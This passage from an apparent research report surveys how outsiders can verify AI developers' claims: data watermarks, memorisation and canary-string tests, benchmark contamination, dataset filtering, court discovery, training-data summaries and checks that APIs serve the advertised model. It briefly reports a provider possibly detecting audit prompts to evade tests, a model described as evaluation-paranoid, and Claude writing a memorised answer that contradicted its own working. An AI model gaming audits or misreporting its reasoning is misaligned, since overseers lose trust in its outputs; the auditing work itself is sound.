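An AUC of 0.748 is far too low to prove that a model was trained on a single book. If the scores of planted and unplanted sequences follow bell curves of equal width, one such trap would reveal training about 24% of the time at a 5% false positive rate, and less than 2% of the time at 0.1%. Combining independent traps from 18 books would raise the detection rate at 0.1% to about 80%. The traps would also be hard to fit into a book, because 1,000 copies of a 100-token sequence take up 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the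 experiment. A news site could more easily hide one copy in each of 1,000 articles.

The gap between the 1,000 copies needed here and the 90 needed for BLOOM is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that marks are easier to detect in larger models and in models trained on less text. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as the model here and trained on roughly a ninth as much text. This leaves publishers unsure how many copies they need for a model that is larger than BLOOM and also trained on far more text.

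### Facts and cues that appear in answers

All of the tests so far need the model's token probabilities. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, designed a mark that a tester can look for by asking questions. They invented a dish called Heritage Pie and drew its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists of about 50 options each, getting Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then wrote many different documents about the pie. Because the draw was random, any fixed set of four answers had only about a 1 in 6 million chance of matching all four details, even if a chatbot already tended to name Argentina.

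In models with 160 million parameters, the team could detect the marks from the models' loss once the training data included 256 marked documents. The team also further trained OLMo-7B, a finished open model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. After another round of training on trivia questions, the model gave the right details 76.5% of the time. That is a strong result, but the documents made up about half a percent of the added text and came near the end of training. A publisher's pages would normally be a much smaller share of a training set containing trillions of tokens.

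One objection is that the owner is publishing falsehoods. Cui and colleagues reply that the text can be invisible to people who visit the page, so only unauthorised scrapers are affected. But the chatbot might later tell its users that Heritage Pie is a real dish. A plausible fact is also more likely than a random string to spread to other websites, which would violate the condition that the mark not affect what others publish. The tester also has to turn off live search, or the chatbot could look the pie up.

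*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark a document without changing its visible text. The mark is made of invisible Unicode characters and has two parts, a cue and a reply, which are placed at different points in the document. The tester later sends the model a passage containing the cue and checks whether the reply appears in the output. The owner draws the mark from a set of 100 and records a cryptographic commitment to it. The tester also runs the same test on the 99 unused marks.

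The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, training the finished models further on a small collection, usually of 1,000 documents. When 40 to 60 of the documents were marked, the test detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%), and no unused mark's reply appeared in more than 100,000 attempts. The guaranteed false positive rate is still 1%, because 99 unused marks aren't enough to establish a lower one. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method works for marks seen during a large model's initial training, when each document has much less influence.

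### Marks made by rewording

Another group of methods changes the visible wording slightly. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) draw 250 pairs of common words at random and have a language model edit the text so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. Later they ask the suspect model for 20,000 short texts and check whether the chosen pairs appear together unusually often compared with the other possible pairs.

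Suppose there are 100,000 possible pairs and 2,000 of them are unusually frequent in the model's output. A random set of 250 should include about 5 of the 2,000. If the owner's set includes 15, the p-value is about 0.0002. As in the rank test, the calculation relies only on the random draw, not on assumptions about the model.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 marked exam questions and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. They then tested the method from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which rewrites the whole text with a model that favours tokens selected by a secret key. A model trained on the rewritten text should favour the same tokens. This method succeeded in 36 of the 60 runs. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the TRACE method requires control over the rewriting model's choice of tokens and so had to use a much weaker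 model than the one that made the word-pair edits.

Shetty and colleagues instead have a language model write ten paraphrases of each document. They then publish one whose Min-K%-style score is close to the original's. To test a suspect model, they compare its scores for the two versions with those of a second model that never saw the paraphrase. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on four marked collections mixed with 5 billion other tokens and obtained p-values between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶⁰.

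Those numbers are less conclusive than they look. When the team ran the same test on the model before it had trained on the marked text, three of the four p-values were below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.003. A sound test would rarely produce such results. This probably happened because the second model is an imperfect stand-in for the suspect model without the marked text, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues identified in membership inference. Shetty and colleagues compensate by requiring a p-value below 10⁻⁴. This threshold separated all eight cases correctly, but they chose it by judgement, and another pair of models might need a stricter one.

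STAMP, an earlier paraphrase method, publishes one version of a text and keeps others private, so the owner can compare the published version with unpublished ones. But it uses a t-test on the scores instead of ranking them, and Huang and colleagues found that its false positive rate can exceed the advertised level. Choosing the published version at random therefore isn't enough to guarantee that level if the test relies on assumptions that the random choice doesn't ensure.

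### Results from a simulation

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 across 36,000 trials of five kinds of mark, with detection rates from 33% to 78%. Weinberg argues that the method suits court proceedings, but the trials were simulated without a language model. A program drew random numbers to stand for a model's probabilities and raised the average for "trained" models by an amount Weinberg had set using earlier research.

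The finding that larger models and more frequent marks make detection easier was therefore built into the formula. The apparent resistance to paraphrasing was built in too, since the program assumed that 31% of the signal would survive a complete rewrite. Weinberg acknowledges that the next step is to test real models. Until someone does, the detection rates describe only the simulator, and publishers can't use them to predict how well detection would work in practice.

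### Testing a commercial model

Most commercial developers don't release the token probabilities that many of these tests need, so owners who can only read a model's answers have fewer options. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes a mark that makes a model's continuations unstable, describes loss-based checks as impractical with commercial APIs.

| Mark | Largest model tested | Marked material | Result | Access needed |
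|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 176 billion parameters, using existing hashes | About 90 occurrences | Reliable at the 5% level | Probabilities |
| Copyright trap | 1.3 billion, full training | 1,000 copies in one book | AUC 0.748 | Probabilities |
| Chosen paraphrase | 410 million, further training | 216 to 500 documents | Detected in all four collections | Probabilities |
| Fictitious fact | 7 billion, further training | 1,000 documents | 76.5% of answers correct | Answers only |
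| Invisible cue | 7 billion, fine-tuning | 40 to 60 documents | 29 of 30 marks detected | Answers only |
| Word pairs | 9 billion, fine-tuning | 1,000 exam questions | Detected in 58 of 60 runs | Answers only |

Methods that need only a model's answers have worked best in fine-tuning or further training, where marked text is a larger share of the data. An opted-out news article would more likely enter a model during initial training, where the evidence comes mainly from tests that need the model's probabilities. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party, such as a court-appointed expert, could run those tests with access that the public doesn't have. The developer would have to reveal the probabilities for the marks but not its training data.

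None of these teams used marked text to test a commercial model with secret training data. The closest case is BLOOM, where the researchers could look up whether the text was in the training data.

### Marks that disappear in cleaning

When developers clean their training data, they commonly remove repeated text. This step, called deduplication, weakens marks that rely on repetition. Cui and colleagues found that a standard filter for exact repeats removed about half of the copies of a 100-token passage but missed random 10-character strings, which were too short to trigger it. A filter for text that was both unusually frequent and unusually hard or easy to predict caught both kinds of mark. The documents about Heritage Pie passed every filter because each was worded differently.

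Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers remove only duplicate documents, because searching terabytes of text for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. Owners can also vary the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) plants near-copies of a trap instead of exact ones. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, however, more varied documents were harder to filter out but left a weaker mark, so the owner needed more of them.

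Invisible characters survived six standard cleaning pipelines in Li and colleagues' tests, but a filter aimed at such characters would remove them, and so would paraphrasing. Removing a mark can hide a real violation, because the developer may delete the hidden string and still train on the article, but it can't cause a false accusation. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a developer honoured an opt-out, especially if the owner marked only a few dozen pages.

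### Text that arrives through someone else's copy

A detected mark shows that the text reached the training data, but it may have arrived by a route that the developer's promise doesn't cover. The publisher can rule out some routes in advance. If it puts the mark only in articles first published after it opted out, the developer can't have collected them while it had permission. The publisher can also create separate marks for its website, its licensed feeds and the versions it sends to partner sites. A model that has learned only the website's mark probably didn't get the text from a partner. Random strings work best for this, since Wei and colleagues found that as many as 16 of them could share a training set with little loss of strength.

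Separate marks can't distinguish a developer's own crawl of a website from a copy someone else made, because both carry the same mark. To tell them apart, the publisher would need the developer's records of where it obtained each document.

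## Checking what was left out of training data

Data watermarks help only owners who added them before a developer collected their text. Developers also say they removed material nobody marked in advance, such as benchmark questions, pirated books, images of child abuse or text about biological weapons. An outsider can look for signs of this material in the model's answers, examine the dataset if the developer has published it, or rely on documents that a court or law requires the developer to produce.

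### Books that a model can complete

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text 14 models could reproduce from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Several of the models, including Meta's Llama family, are known to have trained on Books3, so the team could check its results against known training data.

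The procedure takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and calculates the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. It then moves ten characters further into the book and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end. The probability for a passage is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only about once in 200 attempts. The team counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

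Cooper and colleagues checked that this threshold excluded lucky guesses by running the procedure on books published after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. In one novel, about 62,000 passages all scored below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations. A match on unusual text is therefore very strong evidence that the model trained on that text, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it didn't. This table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would complete at least once in 100 attempts. All three models had trained on both books.

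| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Prompted with only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. A tester who tried *Sandman Slim* would have recovered almost none of its text and might have wrongly concluded that Meta had left it out of the training data. Longer prompts can also reveal more memorisation. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* found to be memorised rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the team supplied 800 tokens of context instead of 50.

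A match can also come from somewhere other than the book. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, completed a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A model that recites an entire novel may also have learned it from a lawful copy. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "acquired physical texts" among its sources, so a long recitation by that model would not show that Anthropic had used a pirated file.

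### Reciting the BIG-bench canary string

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced a canary string in 2022. This is a fixed, public identifier that authors place in documents so developers can filter those documents out of training data. It is one of more than 10³⁶ possible strings, so a model that reproduces it without search was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

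The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both recite the canary string, and lists GPT-4 and two older Claude models as earlier cases. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concluded in November 2025 that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But people also quote the string in ordinary articles, as *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* points out. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches for the contents of benchmarks and doesn't filter on the string, so its training data could include many discussions of the string without any of the test questions. However, Google's approach can remove only the benchmarks the company knows to look for.

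Claude Opus 4.5 is a harder case to explain, because Anthropic reported dropping documents that contained the BIG-bench string before training the model. If the model recites the string, some copies must have got past the filter. Perhaps a line break split the string, or the filter didn't cover every source. Either would be a filtering failure, but it wouldn't show that the benchmark's questions also got through.

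A tester could check directly for benchmark questions in the training data by giving the model the first half of 200 little-known benchmark questions and of 200 unpublished questions by the same writers. If the model completed 30 of the published questions word for word and none of the unpublished ones, the published questions were probably in its training data. Anthropic disclosed a similar case in 2026. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 made up instructions from Jones Foods, a fictitious company in transcripts from a published experiment, and Anthropic said it had trained the model on those transcripts.

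For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used two other filters, which also had gaps. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, so a forum post about a single question would pass. The other removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark, but changing one token in every 20 leaves no matching sequences. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines such reworded duplicates, including whether training on some of them improves a model's answers to other questions in the same benchmark.

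Anthropic found the problem in its own data after noticing an odd answer to a question from AIME, a mathematics competition. Claude ended its working with the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add the numerator and denominator, which gives 60,671. Instead it wrote 237, the correct answer to the question, and Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. The answer alone doesn't prove that, because a few lines earlier Claude had reached 27904 for the numerator, and 27904/32768 reduces to 109/128, whose parts add up to 237. Claude might have done the right calculation without writing it down. Anthropic settled the matter by searching its training data, where it found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models. An outsider could have noticed the odd answer but couldn't have searched the data.

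### What filtering does to a model's knowledge

When a developer says it removed dangerous technical text, outsiders can question the model to see whether it knows the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how filtering affects such knowledge by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent the documents flagged in the final phase to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them.

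O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could do well while knowing nothing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Models trained on the filtered data scored near chance on this version and showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. Even a score of exactly 25% would not rule out some knowledge, because a model that knew about 3% of the answers and guessed the rest could easily get that score.

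A chatbot may also fail to answer because its developer trained it to refuse, or to suppress what it had learned. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Both kinds of model did about equally badly on ordinary questions about biological threats. After further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. The filtered models were also much more resistant to training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats.

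Harmless further training is therefore a good way to tell suppressed from missing knowledge, but it requires a copy of the weights. A tester with only black-box access sees the same wrong answer or refusal in both cases. Testers should also turn off search, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Even without filtering, a model may lack knowledge of a subject because it is too small to have learned it or because the developer's sources never covered it. O'Brien and colleagues could rule this out because they had trained an otherwise similar model on unfiltered data, but outsiders rarely have such a model. The lack of this comparison also undermines membership inference. O'Brien and colleagues also note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text without specifying precisely what they removed, how much, or how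 they checked the result. Such vague claims are hard to refute, because a model that knows some virology may have learned it from text the filter was never meant to remove.

### The examination of LAION-5B

If a developer publishes its dataset, outsiders can search it instead of questioning the model. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, compiled from the web by the non-profit LAION. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on images from this list. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B linked to known images of child sexual abuse.

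Most American institutions cannot legally view child sexual abuse images, so researchers often use perceptual hashing, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A program turns each image into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported that researchers had identified more than 1,000 such images, although they had checked only part of the dataset.

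That is roughly one image in five million. A tester who checked a million links at random would have had about an 82% chance of finding none of these images, and could easily have concluded that the dataset was clean. LAION's staff had said in a public chat that they had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

LAION took its datasets offline after the report. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford team asked anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and wanted download sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 LAION released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its list with those of child-protection organisations.

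If this kind of search found nothing, it would rule out only known images that were still available at their original addresses. A match doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the image. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". But a developer that filtered its own copy before training could truthfully say it had removed images that were still in the public version.

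### Book collections revealed in court

Lawsuits give outsiders a view of datasets that developers have not published. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books, and discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records, showed where Anthropic had got them. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, bought and scanned millions of printed books, and trained models on selections from the resulting library. Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

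Meta had already named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model. Records in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that it had also downloaded books from Library Genesis and Anna's Archive, another pirate collection. Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff, wrote *Sandman Slim*, the book that Cooper and colleagues could hardly extract at all. The judge likewise noted that no one had got Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. Tests of the model alone would have missed what the company's records established. (Meta won the case in June 2025 for other reasons, so the ruling does not cast doubt on the downloads.)

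Discovery can also support a developer's claim that it left something out, if an expert searches the stored training data for a particular book and doesn't find it. The search depends on how complete the company's records are, and it may miss data the company deleted before anyone sued. Much of the evidence stays under seal, and a settlement can end the case before the public sees any of it.

### Training-data summaries in the EU and California

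The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This applies to new models from 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could start enforcing it a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to list large public datasets, name their crawlers, summarise the most relevant domains crawled, and describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It calls this a "common minimal baseline".

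California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is looser. It requires a "high-level" summary covering 12 categories of information and applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level". Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, says the law sets no specific penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents by the deadline, while xAI sued the state's attorney general. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions and no details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

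The EU summaries vary widely in how much they let an outsider check. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open model family Apertus 1.5, is worth comparing with Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.

| Subject | Apertus 1.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links to the large ones, with a full list online | Common Crawl, with no version given, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
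| Crawling | Says that it used crawlers but gives no names or domains | Names ClaudeBot and the dates of collection; describes types of site |
| Opt-outs | Removed sites that had barred common AI crawlers by January 2025, including from copies dating back to 2013 | ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate" |
| Illegal content | Names the method and training data of its filter for toxic text | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

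A publisher that barred AI crawlers in 2024 could test the Apertus claim by searching the training data for its own articles. It would need the filtered versions, because the institute removed pages from the public datasets before training. The institute promises to release the data it republishes, but it had not yet published the code that prepared the new text data when it issued the summary. The summary also lists a 12-million-image subset of LAION but does not mention checking it against known abuse images. The subset is public, so anyone with lawful access to a database of those images' fingerprints could run that check.

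The same publisher could check little using Anthropic's summary. The summary doesn't include the version of Common Crawl used, so the publisher can't tell which copies of its pages were available for training, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for exceptions. The publisher can test only one statement well, that ClaudeBot obeys robots.txt, by checking its own server log. In Anthropic's defence, the Act asks for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and allows for trade secrets. Publishing everything is also easier for a public research project than for a company whose competitors would read the list.

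*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries using up to 242 separate scores. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which applies the method, gives Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. In early December 2026 the lab listed 80 summaries there, and another 46 models that it believed should have one. The graders rate how clear and complete a summary is, but they can't compare it with the training data. They also skip questions that don't apply, so a developer that falsely denied using synthetic data would lose no marks on the follow-up questions.

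The summaries are often vague. In August, the lab reviewed 39 of them and found that none named the websites crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says its disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a reader can't tell from the document whether a later version used different data.

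### Which evidence can confirm an absence

Inspecting a published dataset comes closest to confirming that something was left out. A complete search can establish that a particular text isn't there, although it may miss reworded copies and unknown images. The tester still has to show that the model was trained on that dataset and nothing else. A cryptographic commitment made at the time of training could help show this.

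Compelled disclosure ranks next because court discovery can confirm, from the records that survive, that something was left out of the training data. A published summary only states that it was left out, so readers have to take the developer's word for it unless the data are also available.

Tests of missing knowledge rank third. With the weights and a comparable unfiltered model, outsiders can use them to show that a subject was probably largely absent from training, but not that any particular document was. Reproduction tests rank last because they can only disprove a claim that a model never trained on a book. One long, distinctive passage can be enough to do that, but a model can train on a book and still reproduce almost none of it, as happened with *Sandman Slim*.

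## Testing the deployed model and its restrictions

Users see a service with a model's name on it, not how the model was trained. By using that name, the developer promises that the service runs that model. The developer's rules about who may use the service, and for what, are also promises. Outsiders can test many of these promises by sending prompts and grading the answers. They can't do this for limits that apply only inside a customer's own systems, or for agents that a developer runs privately.

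### Comparing a service with the model it names

Large models are expensive to run, so a company selling access has a reason to serve a cheaper one under the same name. It might swap in a smaller model, or quantize the real one, which means storing its weights with less precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for models with public weights, where a tester can run the genuine model and compare it with the service:

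1. Choose the prompts, for example 25 requests to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the genuine model and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, measure similarity as the share of positions where both have the same character.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of answers:
   distance = (average similarity within the genuine set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)
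5. Shuffle the labels "genuine" and "service" among the answers, recompute the distance, and repeat many times.

Suppose answers from the genuine model match each other at 12% of positions, answers from the service match each other at 14%, and mixed pairs match at 10%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2(0.10) = 0.06. If 3 of 999 random shuffles of the labels give a distance of 0.06 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. If both systems ran the same model with the same settings, the labels would be arbitrary, and the real distance would rarely be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

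In simulations at a 5% false positive rate, the median detection rate for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's services failed every test. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.

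A flag means that the answers differ from the genuine model's, but the company may not have swapped the model. Perplexity's answers, for example, varied less than the genuine model's, which a different randomness setting could also cause.

### Honest services that fail the test

Companies that serve the right model still choose its temperature (how randomly it picks words), penalties for repetition and default instructions, often without publishing them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these choices as the main obstacle to a fair test. A tester who compares a service with one standard configuration may accuse an honest company, but allowing for every reasonable configuration may mean missing real substitutions. When the team calibrated two older tests, including the one from 2024, to allow for all these configurations, neither detected a simulated service that sent 10%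 of its requests to another model.

Their own method runs each answer through the genuine model and measures how surprising it is under that model. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, because an honest company's settings tend to shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The service fails if this count is higher than honest configurations normally produce. For 200 answers, the limit was five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request.

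The false positive rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings. When the answers were long, it detected an older version of the same model 69% of the time if one outside company served that version, but almost never if the model's developer served it. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar settings off the list of honest configurations, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

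*AgentProv* (2026) also warns that tests based on text can accuse honest companies, and instead compares the tools that models choose. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it evaluated, but a detection rate alone doesn't show how often a test makes false accusations. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the further risk that a dishonest company could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Prompts that resemble ordinary use are harder to recognise.

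### Resold access to commercial models

Outsiders can't run GPT-5 or Gemini themselves, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model services from three of these resellers by fingerprinting, in which they sent each service a fixed set of questions and identified the known model whose answers were closest. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was not the advertised model.

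In tests on services the team had set up itself, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. The individual matches are less certain. Two services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini most resembled the larger GPT-4o and GPT-5, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply. Fingerprinting can also only match a service to a model on its list, so it can name the wrong model when the true one isn't there.

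A correct match also doesn't guarantee the same quality. The method identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. These mismatches are evidence about the resellers, since OpenAI and Google had made no promise about what an unauthorised seller would supply.

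### Detecting silent changes

When a commercial model's weights are secret, outsiders can still compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of each reply. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, they looked for lasting shifts in the averages. At GPT-4.1 prices, monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year.

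The team found 37 suspected changes at seven companies, 34 of them in models with public weights. None was at OpenAI, where the team monitored 19 services for a combined 6.9 years. The rule of three described earlier gives an upper bound of about 0.43 detectable changes per service per year at OpenAI, if changes at different services are independent. The bound doesn't cover smaller changes, because the team reported a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the running average.

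When the researchers asked companies about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only where a company releases token probabilities, as 23% of reachable services on the marketplace OpenRouter did.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on some prompts two words are nearly tied and both appear. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The team found such prompts by trial and error, sampled each one 50 times to record the model's normal behaviour, and then sampled it three times a day.

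When two words are tied, three samples will all be the same word a quarter of the time, so one prompt would give frequent false alarms. If five prompts are independent, this will happen on all of them by chance only about once in 1,000 days. The team also ignored shifts that lasted less than four days. Over 23 days it found eight lasting changes among 53 services. One matched a notice in Together AI's public changelog that requests for an older Mistral model would go to an entirely different one, so a tester should check the company's announcements before calling a change unannounced.

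### When users notice before the company does

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three infrastructure faults, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted it had taken too long to notice them. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes selected worse responses than it should have. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

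If the faulty answers were spread at random, someone who sent ten prompts at that point had about a 17% chance of seeing none. Most others would have seen only one or two, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The users were right that something had changed, but they couldn't know why. Many people suspect companies of lowering quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025): "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

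An outsider could test Anthropic's statement by comparing answers from the busiest and quietest hours over several weeks. The comparison should measure quality, such as the share of programming tasks solved. A more sensitive test could mislead, because servers process requests in groups whose size depends on demand, and group size alone slightly alters a model's probabilities. A lasting drop in quality at busy times would count against the statement, though a fault that appeared only under heavy load could cause one without any decision by the company.

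A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. One of the causes was an instruction, added on 16 April to make answers shorter, that made the code worse even though users were still getting the advertised model. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

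OpenAI has also switched models partway through a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the service had begun sending some messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but The Decoder noted that it did not otherwise notify users. An identity test that used only Wikipedia fragments would never have triggered the switch, so testers need prompts on topics where a company has reason to treat users differently.

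### Testing limits with paired accounts

A tester can check a restriction that depends on who the user is by opening accounts that differ in one attribute and sending them the same requests. Suppose a developer says its chatbot won't give betting advice to anyone under 18. The tester gives half the accounts a 15-year-old's birth date and half a 25-year-old's, and keeps the device, country, subscription and prompts the same.

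One clear betting tip to a 15-year-old's account would contradict the developer's statement. To find out whether the chatbot takes age into account at all, the tester has to compare refusal rates. The number of accounts needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true refusal rates, 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chatbot refuses adults 70% of the time and minors 85% of the time, the tester needs about 118 accounts in each group. Sending 118 prompts from one account wouldn't do, because they would not be independent trials.

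The comparison also needs controls:

- **Harmless questions** show whether the younger accounts get refusals on everything.
- **Two groups of adult accounts** show how much refusal rates differ by chance.
- **Older accounts** matter if the developer estimates age from behaviour, because it may not have enough information about a user who joined that morning.

Country limits are harder to isolate. A service may judge location from the network address, phone number or payment card, and these can indicate different countries. A tester in London who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a barred country may be refused because the service blocks VPNs. Connecting through the same VPN company to a permitted country would show whether the service was blocking the VPN or the country.

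Graders shouldn't know which account each answer came from, and they need a rule for scoring partial help, such as an answer that declines to recommend a bet but explains how to compare odds. If graders mistake 5% of refusals for help, a chatbot that refused all 200 requests would appear to have broken its rule about ten times, so a second grader should check every apparent violation.

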